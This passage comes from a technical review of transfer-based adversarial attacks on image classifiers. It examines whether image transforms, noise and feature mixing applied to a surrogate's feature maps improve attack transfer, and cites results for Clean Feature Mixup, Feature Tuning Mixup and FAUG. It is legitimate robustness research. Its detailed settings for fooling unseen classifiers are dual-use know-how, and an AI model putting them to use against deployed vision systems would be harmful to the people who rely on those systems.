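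This is good evidence that a network can learn from flipped and cropped feature maps, but weaker evidence that these maps match those of flipped and cropped images. The detector adapts to the altered maps during training, as the spatial transformer networks do. Fang and colleagues also attribute the gain mainly to objects appearing in new positions, which makes different parts of the decoder responsible for finding them. That benefit doesn't require the maps to match closely, and a transfer attack on an already trained classifier has no equivalent benefit.

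### Why a mismatch need not harm an attack

The proof gives Byun and colleagues' "domain gap" a precise meaning for spatial transforms. Rotating or rescaling a feature map generally does not produce the feature map of the rotated or rescaled image, so the usual justification for image transforms, that the transformed image still shows the same object, does not apply. Whether this mismatch harms the attack depends on whether the later layers still classify the altered map well enough to give useful gradients. Wu and Luo's neighbour swaps, for example, made attacks more successful even though they don't correspond to any ordinary image transform.

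A perfect match would also give the attacker nothing new. If T(φ(x)) equalled φ(T(x)) for every image, the surrogate would produce the same scores and gradient whether the attacker transformed the image or the feature map, and the only advantage would be the computation saved by reusing one feature map for several transforms. The feature transform can add variety beyond the image transform only where the two results differ, so an attacker may want some mismatch, provided the surrogate still recognises what is in the image.

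## Whether feature values and channels can be treated like pixels and colours

Changing an image's brightness or contrast alters its pixel values but not their positions, so the proof about spatial transforms does not cover these changes. An attacker can easily apply the same arithmetic to a feature map, but whether the later layers can still classify the result depends on how closely feature values resemble pixel values.

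### Ranges of pixels and features

Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in all three colour channels, so a value of 200 is high in any channel of any image. Feature values have no fixed upper limit, and before a ReLU they have no lower limit either. A layer can have hundreds or thousands of channels, and a value that is normal in one may be extreme in another.

Researchers who compress networks by storing feature values in fewer bits have measured these differences. *FQ-ViT* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared the ranges of channels near the end of several networks. In ResNet-152, the widest channel had a range of 21.6 and the median channel had a range of 4.2. In Swin-B, a vision transformer, the ranges were 622.5 and 15.5. *RepQuant* (2024) reports ranges from 0.8 to 26.5 within a single early layer of another transformer, DeiT-S. *Joint Post-Training Quantization of Vision Transformers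 with Learned Prompt-Guided Data Generation* (2026) still rescales each channel separately, because one shared scale loses too much information.

*FQ-ViT* also shows that storing features like pixels can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. An ordinary image has 256 evenly spaced levels per colour. Rounding the values in each layer of the transformer ViT-L to 256 levels, evenly spaced between the layer's lowest and highest value, cut its accuracy from 85.8% to 3.4%. The paper's own method, which multiplies the spacing by 1, 2, 4 or 8 depending on the channel and also stores attention values differently, kept accuracy at 85.0%. Both methods also round the network's weights. The smallest transformer tested lost little more than a percentage point under the simple method, so unequal channels are not always this damaging.

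Some individual values also matter a great deal. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in the vision transformers CLIP and DINOv2, a few feature values are far larger than the rest and nearly the same for every image. Setting the two largest in CLIP to zero lowered its accuracy markedly, but setting them to their average made almost no difference. The later layers therefore rely on these values as constants. A third model, MAE, had no such values.

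### Halving features and dimming images

A single unit in the next layer shows how a change in scale can do harm. It computes max(0, w·z + b), where z contains the feature values it receives, w its weights, and b a fixed offset called the bias. Suppose that w·z = 2 and b = −1.5. The table shows what happens when the attacker multiplies all the features by the same factor:

| Factor | w·z | w·z + b | Output |
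|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Halving the features reduces the unit's output to zero, and doubling them multiplies it by five. When the output is zero, the unit's gradient is also zero, so the attack gets no information through it about how to change the pixels.

The bias causes this, because if b were 0, halving the features would halve the output. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that in a whole ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the output by that number. In such a network, halving the image and halving one of its feature maps would give the same class scores. But biases grow during training, so in a trained network the two operations differ.

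Dimming an image can switch off units in the first layer in the same way, but classifiers still tolerate it well, and the scaled-copy attack relies on this tolerance. They probably tolerate it because photographs vary in brightness, so training has already adjusted every layer to the feature maps that dark images produce. Those maps differ from ordinary maps with all their values halved. The tolerance has limits even for images, as Lin and colleagues found when they brightened images strongly.

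The effect of halving a feature map also depends on whether and how the network rescales features between layers. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, which rescales features with fixed numbers from training when the network classifies an image, so a halved map stays too small. Transformers usually use layer normalisation, which computes the scale from each input. *Layer Normalization* (2016) shows that this cancels any rescaling of a single input.

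In most vision transformers, layer normalisation only partly cancels a change in the overall scale of the features, because each block adds its output to a running total that bypasses the normalisation. If the attacker halves that total, the next block still adds its usual amount, which is now twice as large relative to everything added before it. Layer normalisation also does not cancel changes that differ from channel to channel.

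### Combinations of channels

Changing features can also activate parts of a network that stay inactive on natural features, and this can affect the output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls these parts "hidden pathways".

Mixing the feature maps of two images with a different ratio for each channel can activate a unit that neither image activates, even if every channel stays within its usual range. Suppose a unit receives two channels with weights 1 and −1 and a bias of −1, so it responds only when the first channel exceeds the second by more than 1. If one image gives the values (4, 4) and another gives (0, 0), the unit is off for both, since w·z + b is −1 each time. Mixing the two images with the same ratio for both channels still gives −1. But if the first channel stays at 4 while the second moves three quarters of the way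 to 0, the unit receives (4, 1) and its output is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2.

Clean Feature Mixup draws its mixing ratios separately for each channel, so it can produce unnatural combinations of channels. Drawing the ratios separately made its attacks slightly more successful in the main ablation, so such combinations do not necessarily harm an attack.

### Frozen Feature Augmentation

The closest test of ordinary image transforms on feature maps comes from research on training classifiers rather than attacking them. In *Frozen Feature Augmentation for Few-Shot Image Classification*, Bär, Houlsby and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) applied eighteen of these transforms to features from vision transformers to train a classifier from very few labelled images.

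The researchers ran each training image through a pretrained transformer and stored the output of its last block, which they arranged in a 14 by 14 grid with up to 1,024 channels. They then kept the transformer fixed and trained a small classifier on these stored maps, which they transformed at random during training.

They identified the number of channels and the range of values as the two basic differences between images and features. To deal with the channels, they left out transforms that need exactly three colours, such as random changes of hue. To deal with the range, they mapped every feature value f to a number between 0 and 1, applied the transform T, and mapped the result back:

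$$p = \frac{f - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}} \qquad\qquad f' = T(p)\,(f_{\max} - f_{\min}) + f_{\min}$$

In the standard version, the minimum and maximum come from the whole feature map, and every value gets the same random change. A second version draws a separate random change for each channel but keeps the shared minimum and maximum. A third also uses each channel's own minimum and maximum.

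The choice of range makes a large difference when some channels have much wider ranges than others. Suppose a map's values run from −4 to 6 and the brightness transform adds 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1. With the shared range, this adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 to every feature value. In a channel that only runs from 0 to 1, a value of 0.5 becomes 2.5, far outside that channel's range. With the channel's own range, it becomes 0.7.

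### Results for the eighteen transforms

The main test used a large transformer, ViT-L/16, which Google had pretrained on about three billion images. The small classifier then learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes from 1, 5, 10 or 25 images per class. The table shows how many percentage points each transform added to its accuracy, using the standard version and the best strength that the researchers found for each:

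| Transform | Effect on the feature map | 1 image | 5 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *None (accuracy, %)* | | *57.9* | *78.8* | *80.9* | *83.2* |
| **Geometric** | | | | | |
| Rotate | Turns it | −1.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Shear-x | Slants it sideways | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Shear-y | Slants it vertically | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Translate-x | Shifts it sideways | −1.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
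| Translate-y | Shifts it vertically | −1.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| **Crop and drop** | | | | | |
| Crop | Keeps a random part | +3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Resized crop | Enlarges it, then crops | +1.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Inception crop | Crops, then resizes the part | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Patch dropout | Removes random cells | +0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Stylistic** | | | | | |
| Brightness | Adds a constant | +4.8 | +1.1 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
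| Contrast | Scales the values | +2.8 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Equalize | Evens out how often values occur | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Invert | Swaps high and low values | +2.7 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Posterize | Rounds to fewer levels | +3.7 | +0.8 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Sharpness | Changes local detail | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Solarize | Inverts extreme values | +1.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Other** | | | | | |
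| JPEG | Compresses each channel | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Mixup | Blends two maps and their labels | −1.4 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

All five geometric transforms lowered accuracy in every setting, while brightness, contrast and posterize raised it with 1, 5 and 10 images per class. The geometric losses are small, at most 0.3 points with five or more images. They probably have a cause other than the failure of most spatial transforms to carry over, although they appear to match the proof of that failure.

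The small classifier combines the cells by attention pooling, a weighted average whose result does not depend on their order, so moving cells around does not affect its output. Losing cells hardly matters either, since the researchers could drop more than half of them without lowering accuracy. A shift or rotation would therefore affect this classifier mainly through the cells it leaves empty at the edges, which the transform presumably fills with some artificial value. A classifier that depends on the arrangement of cells, as the later layers of ResNet-50 do, might respond quite differently.

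Giving each channel its own random change helped brightness most:

| Transform and version | 1 image | 5 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, same change everywhere | +4.8 | +1.1 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Brightness, separate change per channel | +5.9 | +1.5 | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| Brightness, separate change and range per channel | +6.1 | +1.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Contrast, same change everywhere | +2.8 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
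| Contrast, separate change per channel | +2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Posterize, same change everywhere | +3.7 | +0.8 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Posterize, separate change per channel | +5.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0.0 |

The two per-channel versions of brightness look equally good in the table, but it shows only the best strength for each. Brightness with the shared range worked well only when the changes were small, while the version with separate ranges beat the baseline at every strength. This is what one would expect if a shared range pushes narrow channels too far. Bär and colleagues also tried changing every value independently and report, without giving figures, that this did significantly worse in early experiments. They suspect that it alters the features too much.

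The large gains with one image per class are partly due to a weak baseline. When the researchers added weight decay, a standard remedy for overfitting that keeps a network's weights small, the baseline rose from 57.9% to 62.0%, and brightness with separate ranges added only 1.7 points instead of about 6. A simple linear classifier without any transforms reached 66.5%, higher than the 65.6% from the best pair of transforms, brightness followed by posterize.

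With five or more images per class, brightness beat the linear classifier. It also usually helped on seven other datasets, where it raised average accuracy over the baseline with weight decay by 4.4 points with one image per class, 2.0 with five, 2.6 with ten and 1.0 with 25.

### What carries over to an attack

Like the spatial transformer networks, Bär and colleagues' classifier could adapt to transformed features during training, whereas an attacker's surrogate stays fixed. Inversion swaps high and low feature values, turning a weak response into a strong one, which should badly disrupt a fixed layer's output. Yet it raised the classifier's accuracy by 2.7 points when training used one image per class. This suggests that a transform can help training without preserving what the features represent in an existing network.

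Posterize is a similar case. It rounds features at least as coarsely as the 8-bit rounding that ruined ViT-L, but it does so in only one place, and the classifier is trained on the rounded values.

Changing every feature value independently has made features worse for training a classifier, but it can apparently still vary an attack's gradients usefully. In the 2026 benchmark, adding random noise to feature maps made the momentum attack more successful.

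The experiments also cover only one type of network, a transformer, and only one depth, after the last block, where little remains except pooling and the final classification. Attacks such as Clean Feature Mixup also alter layers that are followed by much of the network. The experiments also didn't require computing a gradient back to the pixels. The most useful finding for an attacker is probably that a change in brightness should be proportional to each channel's own range, but this still needs testing on a fixed surrogate.

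### Later work on transformed features

In *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the question to convolutional networks and earlier layers. To save computation, they stopped training the early layers partway through, stored their feature maps and discarded the layers. This meant they could no longer transform the images, so they flipped and cropped the stored maps instead.

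They write that doing this directly causes "significant accuracy degradation", but the loss in their results is modest. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The second column is for an older method that also freezes early layers but keeps them, so that training can continue on transformed images.

| Network and data | Normal training | Frozen layers kept | Stored maps transformed | Same, with sensitive channels replaced |
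|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 (fine-tuned) | 93.07 | 92.91 | 92.85 | 93.06 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 (fine-tuned) | 82.60 | 82.35 | 82.26 | 82.43 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 (from scratch) | 74.62 | 73.76 | 73.14 | 73.61 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet (from scratch) | 64.89 | 64.08 | 63.18 | 63.42 |

Transforming the stored maps gave results 0.1 to 0.9 points lower than keeping the frozen layers. Some of that drop may come from compressing the maps to save space. Yang and colleagues report that using no transforms did much worse, but they left those results out of their tables.

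The last column shows their remedy. For each channel, they compared the flipped feature map with the feature map of the flipped image. They flipped the stored channel when the two were similar, but for the channels that differed most, they used a stored copy from the flipped image. This recovered 0.2 to 0.5 points.

Other recent methods learn how to change features instead of applying an image transform to them directly. *Controllable Latent Space Augmentation for Digital Pathology* (2025) trains a generator to imitate the effect of image transforms on the features of a fixed network, including the colour changes, such as shifts in hue, that Bär and colleagues had to leave out. *Group Relative Augmentation for Data Efficient Action Detection* (2025) learns a scale and an offset for each channel of an intermediate layer. In both methods, as in Yang and colleagues' work, the part of the model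 that receives the altered features is still being trained, whereas the surrogate in a transfer attack is fixed.

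## Whether the kind of transform, its strength or its depth does the damage

Moving or rescaling a feature map usually produces values that no ordinary image would give. Some attacks still improve when they rearrange feature maps, so such values do not by themselves ruin an attack. The harm may depend more on the kind of transform, its strength, and the layer where it is applied.

### How to tell when a disturbance is too strong

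A disturbance is too strong when it makes the surrogate classify so badly that the surrogate's gradients no longer guide the attack. The simplest check is to run clean images through the disturbed surrogate and count how many it still classifies correctly.

Attackers need such a check because feature maps have no natural limit like the one on pixels. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* that the size of a change to an image is tied to how visible it is, while the size of the resulting change in a feature map is not. Their attack starts from an existing adversarial example and pushes one layer's features further in the same direction, while keeping the pixel changes within their limit. P2FA (2025) also makes use of the lack of a natural limit on features. Disturbing the surrogate is even less restricted,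 because the disturbance never appears in the image.

Very low surrogate accuracy is a clear sign that a transform disturbs the features too much, but moderate accuracy doesn't prove that the gradients are still good. In the 2023 tests of diversified high-level features, attacks worked best with only 10% of the values replaced, although the surrogate still classified most images correctly with half of the feature values in its later layers masked. An attack can therefore get worse long before the surrogate stops recognising images.

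### Feature Tuning Mixup

Clean Feature Mixup draws its competing features at random. Liang and colleagues suspected that a disturbance designed to counter the particular attack would help more, and Feature Tuning Mixup adds one. The attack and the disturbance have opposite goals:

$$\min_{x}\,\max_{d}\; L\big(F(x; d),\, t\big)$$

Here F(x; d) is the surrogate's output for image x with the disturbances d added to its feature maps, and L is the loss for the chosen class t. The attack changes the pixels to lower the loss, and the disturbances change to raise it again.

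Feature Tuning Mixup makes one small update to its disturbances per step, because finding the best ones each time would take several extra passes through the network. It keeps one disturbance for each eligible layer, all starting at zero, and adds them to the feature maps during every forward pass. It also picks each eligible layer with probability 0.1 and mixes clean features into the picked layers. The backward pass then gives the gradients for the pixels and for the disturbances in the picked layers. The method adds each disturbance's gradient to that disturbance and leaves those in the other layers unchanged.

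The method sets the strength separately from the direction. If u is the layer's feature map, the disturbed map is:

$$\bar{u} = u + \beta\,\lVert u\rVert\,\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

The norm ‖u‖ is the length of the feature map when all its values are treated as one long vector. Dividing d by its norm leaves only its direction, so the norm of the disturbance is always a fixed fraction β of the norm of the features. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Liang and colleagues set β to 0.01.

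For example, suppose a feature map has just two values, 3 and 4, so its norm is 5. The disturbance then has a length of 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. If the first gradient is (6, −8), its direction is (0.6, −0.8), and the disturbed values are 3.03 and 3.96. If the next update adds a gradient of (2, 8), the total becomes (8, 0). If the features themselves have not changed, the disturbance still has a length of 0.05 but now points in the direction (1, 0), so the disturbed values become 3.05 and 4.

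The table compares the method with Clean Feature Mixup on targeted attacks. Both methods also randomly resize the input. The averages over ten convolutional networks include the surrogate, and the times are for ResNet-50 on one graphics card.

| Attack | ResNet-50 surrogate, 10 networks (%) | ResNet-50 surrogate, 5 transformers (%) | Inception-v3 surrogate, 10 networks (%) | Inception-v3 surrogate, 5 transformers (%) | Seconds per image |
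|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Feature Mixup | 74.6 | 21.8 | 39.2 | 8.9 | 1.39 |
| Feature Tuning Mixup | 77.4 | 26.7 | 42.4 | 11.5 | 1.54 |
| Feature Tuning Mixup, two copies | 79.5 | 29.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 2.92 |

The last row shows results for two separately disturbed copies of the surrogate run at once. Excluding the surrogate's own results, a single copy averages 75.1% and 36.7%.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the gains appear on the networks that differ most from it. The attack's success rate rose from 59.3% to 66.6% on Inception-v4 but fell by about one percentage point on ResNet-18. The largest improvement came with the transformer LeViT as the surrogate, which raised average success on eleven other networks from 38.2% to 52.8% once the disturbance was added. This fits the idea that the disturbance stops the attack from relying on peculiarities of the surrogate.

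The disturbance helps only while it is small. Attack success was stable for β below 0.02. Once β exceeded 0.04, success fell substantially on all five target models that Liang and colleagues plotted. A change of 4% is small, but these disturbances are designed to undo the attack, and they are present in every eligible layer on every pass.

### Mixing clean features in every layer

Attack success falls to nearly zero when the attack mixes clean features into every eligible layer on every pass, instead of picking each layer with a probability of 0.1. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the disturbed ResNet-50, which classified only 3.8% of unattacked images correctly in that setting. When they left out the clean features and kept the learned disturbances, the model classified 65.3% correctly even with every eligible layer picked, and attack success stayed fairly stable.

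This is the most direct evidence that too much disturbance can ruin an attack, since accuracy and attack success collapsed together. It is weaker evidence that clean features are a more harmful kind of disturbance, because they were mixed in at a much greater strength than the learned disturbances. In an active layer, the other image's features get an average weight of 37.5%. If the two images' features are uncorrelated and have equal norms, this changes the original features by 0.375 × √2, or about 53% of their norm, while the learned disturbances change them by 1%.

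A simplified calculation shows how quickly clean features can crowd out the attacked image. Suppose the network is a plain chain of n layers that can each mix in clean features. An active layer keeps 62.5% of the current signal on average, and each layer is active with probability p. The expected share of the attacked signal left at the end is:

$$(1 - 0.375\,p)^{n}$$

For 50 layers, this is about 0.15 at p = 0.1 and 6 × 10⁻¹¹ at p = 1. Making each layer active ten times as often reduces the signal by a factor of more than two billion because the losses compound across layers.

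A weaker signal also shrinks the gradient, but that alone would do no harm, because the attack normalises each gradient and keeps only the signs. The harm more likely comes from the ReLUs. When nearly all of a layer's values come from stored features, those features determine which units are active. The gradient then reflects how the pixels would affect a network whose units respond mainly to other images, so it is a poor guide to their effect when the network processes the attacked image.

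The simplification does not hold with skip connections. The mixing happens in a block's convolutions, so the part of the signal that bypasses them gets through most blocks unmixed. The skip connection has its own convolution only where a stage changes the size of the map. If mixing starts in stage 2, the signal on this path passes through three such convolutions and the final layer, so about 0.625⁴ = 15% of it would remain even at p = 1. But the scores also include the blocks' heavily mixed outputs, and the accuracy of 3.8% suggests that these dominate.

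### Which layers are eligible

This calculation depends on how many layers can mix in clean features. Both methods require a convolution's output to be at most 1/16 of the size of the image. "Size" probably means the number of cells, but if it means the grid's width, the rule is much stricter.

The next table applies both readings to the standard TorchVision ResNet-50, which Byun and colleagues used, with images 299 pixels wide. This version has 53 convolutions, including four on skip connections. The first convolution of each later stage still works on the previous stage's finer grid, so the table groups layers by output size.

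| Output grid | Where | Convolutions | Eligible by number of cells (at most 5,587) | Eligible by width (at most 18.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 × 150 | First convolution | 1 | No | No |
| 75 × 75 | Stage 1, start of stage 2 | 11 | No | No |
| 38 × 38 | Rest of stage 2, start of stage 3 | 13 | Yes | No |
| 19 × 19 | Rest of stage 3, start of stage 4 | 19 | Yes | No |
| 10 × 10 | Rest of stage 4 | 9 | Yes | Yes |

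With the final fully connected layer, there are 42 eligible layers by number of cells and 10 by width. In the plain chain, the expected share of the signal left at p = 0.1 is 0.20 for 42 layers and 0.68 for 10. At p = 1, it is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ for 42 layers and 0.009 for 10.

Image size also affects which layers meet the limits. By number of cells, stage 1 narrowly misses the limit with 75 × 75, or 5,625, cells. With images 224 pixels wide, its grid of 56 × 56 cells would meet the limit exactly, and every convolution except the first would be eligible. By width, stage 3 would become eligible in the same way. The rule therefore does not identify a fixed depth at which mixing becomes safe.

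### Why stored features may fail in early layers

Byun and colleagues excluded early layers because low-level features vary a lot when the input is randomly resized. One likely cause is that the resized image no longer lines up with the stored features. With their settings, the padding can add up to 41 pixels on one side before the image shrinks back to 299 pixels, which shifts the content at that edge by about 36 pixels. Because the content also shrinks, the shift decreases to 18 pixels at the centre and zero at the opposite edge.

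The table shows the largest shift in each part of ResNet-50, and the last column compares it with the receptive field. TorchVision's version of ResNet-50 shrinks the grid slightly later within each stage than the original, so its receptive fields after stages 2 to 4 are somewhat smaller.

| Location | Stride (pixels) | Largest shift (cells) | Receptive field (pixels) | Shift as a share of the receptive field |
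|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 2 | 18 | 7 | 515% |
| After stage 1 | 4 | 9 | 35 | 103% |
| After stage 2 | 8 | 4.5 | 91 | 40% |
| After stage 3 | 16 | 2.3 | 267 | 14% |
| After stage 4 | 32 | 1.1 | 427 | 8% |

The shift is about 12% of the map's width at every depth. After the first convolution, a cell in the stored map and the cell it mixes with can depend on patches of the image that are far apart. One patch might contain a strong edge while the other contains plain sky. After stage 4, the two cells depend on almost the same area, so their values are more likely to be similar.

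This explains the exclusion only in part. Clean Feature Mixup usually mixes in features from another image, and these wouldn't match the current image's features even if the grids were perfectly aligned, because objects can be in different places in the two images. Misalignment should therefore matter most when an image receives its own clean features, which happens only one time in twenty in the main experiments.

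The vision transformer ViT offers a partial test because its grid stays the same size in every block. Liang and colleagues selected the outputs of all its fully connected layers for mixing, including the earliest. With ViT as the surrogate, Clean Feature Mixup raised average success on ten convolutional networks from 4.5% to 17.4%, and Feature Tuning Mixup raised it to 18.5%. Mixing features in early layers evidently need not ruin an attack. But ViT's patches are 16 pixels wide, so even its first layers work on a coarse grid, where a shift of 36 pixels is little more than two cells. The early layers of ResNet-50 could be more sensitive.

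### Random noise in early layers

*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes FAUG (feature augmentation), an attack that deliberately disturbs early layers. During an untargeted attack, FAUG adds random noise to the output of one chosen layer. The noise is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which sets its typical size. Adding it requires no extra passes through the network.

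They computed attacks on eight surrogates in ten steps, with the usual pixel limit of 16/255. The table gives average success on the seven other networks in each case:

| Surrogate | Momentum only (%) | With FAUG (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 57.7 | 67.5 |
| VGG-19 | 44.1 | 55.1 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 51.8 | 59.2 |
| Visformer-S | 63.8 | 71.1 |
| PiT-B | 57.7 | 63.0 |
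| ViT-B/16 | 45.2 | 47.9 |
| Swin-B | 43.3 | 54.2 |
| **Average** | **52.4** | **60.0** |

With Swin-B, the noise lowered the attack's success on the surrogate from 99.8% to 88.4% but improved transfer by 11 points. A disturbance can therefore improve transfer even when it makes the attack noticeably worse at fooling the surrogate.

FAUG helps stronger attacks less, raising average success by only about two points when combined with four more advanced gradient methods. In the 2026 benchmark, however, adding random noise to features clearly improved the basic momentum attack, which supports the main result.

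Wang and colleagues report that noise in the shallowest and deepest layers has little effect on a convolutional network's classification accuracy, while noise in intermediate layers has a much larger effect. This seems to contradict Byun and colleagues' decision to avoid shallow layers, but both choices would be reasonable if early layers tolerate random noise well and stored features badly. That may be so because stored features, unlike random noise, contain edges and textures from particular places, which can fail to match the layout of the image.

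Their results for attack success are less tidy. They tried six layers in each of two surrogates and found large differences:

| Surrogate | No noise (%) | Best layer (%) | Worst layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.6 | 61.9 (first convolution) | 46.6 (first pooling layer) |
| Visformer-S | 63.8 | 74.2 (start of stage 3) | 37.0 (start of stage 1) |

(The paper gives σ as 3.0 for this test, but the best ResNet-50 result is identical to the one for σ = 0.3 elsewhere in the paper, so 3.0 is probably a misprint.)

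In ResNet-50, the best and worst layers are both near the start of the network, where only batch normalisation and a ReLU separate the convolution from the pooling. Depth can hardly explain a 15-point difference between layers so close together.

The order of these operations may explain it better. Noise added after the first convolution still passes through the ReLU, which removes negative values, so the next stage receives only zeros and positive values, as it normally does. Noise added after the pooling layer can make values negative, which never happens there normally. Batch normalisation also rescales the values between the two layers, so the same σ may be much larger relative to the usual feature size in one than in the other. Feature Tuning Mixup avoids this second problem by setting its strength as a share of the norm.

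In Visformer-S, an early layer was the worst choice and a later one was the best, so ResNet-50's best layer is a poor guide to where to add noise in other networks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to layer and noise strength. They also chose these settings separately for each surrogate by comparing transfer success, which a real attacker can't measure without access to the target models. The main results may therefore somewhat overstate the gains.

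Huang and colleagues found a way to choose a layer for their own attack using only the surrogate. They attacked each layer in turn and measured how much the features changed throughout the network. The latest layer whose attack still produced a clear peak in this change was usually the best or nearly the best choice for transfer. But a good layer for an attack to target may not be a good layer for random disturbances.

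### Why the size of a disturbance is not enough

FAUG also provides some evidence about the kind of disturbance. Wang and colleagues changed the mean and the standard deviation of the noise separately and measured ResNet-50's classification accuracy. Changing the mean affected accuracy more. Noise with a nonzero mean adds the same amount to every value on average, as a brightness transform does to a feature map.

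Suppose a unit in the next layer adds up 100 feature values, each with a weight of 1. Raising every value by 0.1 raises the sum by 10. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 partly cancels out, so it typically changes the sum by only about √100 × 0.1 = 1. In a real network, positive and negative weights would also offset part of the constant change, but not necessarily all of it. A change in brightness can therefore do much more harm than noise that alters each value by a similar amount.

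This test bears directly on image transforms in feature space and is closer to an attack than the earlier brightness tests, because the network stays fixed. It supports Byun and colleagues' concern in the case of one transform, at least when the attacker adds the same constant to every channel. It doesn't rule out using small changes in brightness, or changes that depend on each channel's range.

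For shifts, the size of the change is misleading in the other direction. Suppose that a channel's values average zero and that adjacent cells have a correlation of ρ. Shifting the channel by one cell then changes it by this share of its norm:

$$\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

Even in a smooth channel with ρ = 0.9, this is 45%, more than ten times the level at which the learned disturbances began to do damage. But a convolution that receives a shifted map mostly produces a shifted output, so the later layers may still recognise the object. The direction of the learned disturbances, by contrast, is chosen to make the surrogate fail. An attacker therefore can't apply one operation's safe limit to another.

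Comparing the effect on the class scores would be fairer. Wang and colleagues did this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores differ only by a positive factor. The similarity averaged 0.91 between the scores for an image and a transformed copy, and 0.90 between the scores from the normal and the noisy surrogate on the same image. FAUG's noise changed the scores about as much as the image transform did, so its advantage over some image transforms does not seem to come from a much stronger disturbance. However, the paper does not report a matched comparison for each transform in its attack tests.

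Results also differed between kinds of random change, though their strengths were not matched exactly. In attacks from ResNet-50, normal noise reached 61.9%, uniform noise within ±0.3 reached 61.2%, and setting 30% of the values to zero reached 56.2%, barely better than no disturbance. The shape of the noise hardly matters, but removing values seems less useful than adding noise to them.

The best strength again depends on the network. With ResNet-50, success was highest at σ = 0.3, the strongest noise tested, so stronger noise might work even better. With Visformer-S, success peaked at σ = 0.2.

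### Whether targeted attacks tolerate less disturbance

FAUG and the Feature Permutation Attack are untargeted, while Clean Feature Mixup and Feature Tuning Mixup are targeted. This difference could explain part of the disagreement about feature transforms. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, so a roughly correct gradient may be enough for it but not for a targeted attack.

One of Byun and colleagues' settings fits this explanation. They mixed features with a probability of 0.1 on ImageNet but 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and wrote that CIFAR-10 needs a higher value because it has only ten classes. With fewer classes, an attack may need less precision to reach the target class, and so may tolerate more disturbance. But the images and networks also differ, and the higher probability may instead be necessary because, with ten classes, another image's clean features more often belong to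 the attacked image's class and so provide less varied competition.

The number of steps suggests the opposite, because a targeted attack that runs for 300 steps instead of 10 has far more chances to average out random errors. Suppose a disturbed gradient gives the right sign for a pixel 55% of the time, independently at each step. A majority vote would be right about 62% of the time over 10 steps, counting ties as half right, and about 96% of the time over 300 steps. Momentum with μ = 1 adds up all past gradients, so it works a little like such a vote, although in a real attack the right sign can change as the image changes.

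Results over the course of an attack are consistent with this. In one of Liang and colleagues' tests, averaging over dimmed copies of the image worked better than Feature Tuning Mixup at first, but fell behind as the number of steps increased. Byun and colleagues likewise found that Clean Feature Mixup takes longer than other methods to reach its highest success rate. Disturbing the features seems to slow an attack early on but improve its results later, which would suit long targeted attacks better than short untargeted ones.

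These experiments don't clearly support either explanation, because Liang and colleagues tested only targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues tested only untargeted ones, and the two groups disturbed different layers in different ways. A direct test would run both types of attack on the same disturbed surrogate, for the same number of steps, and increase the strength of the disturbance until each attack began to fail.
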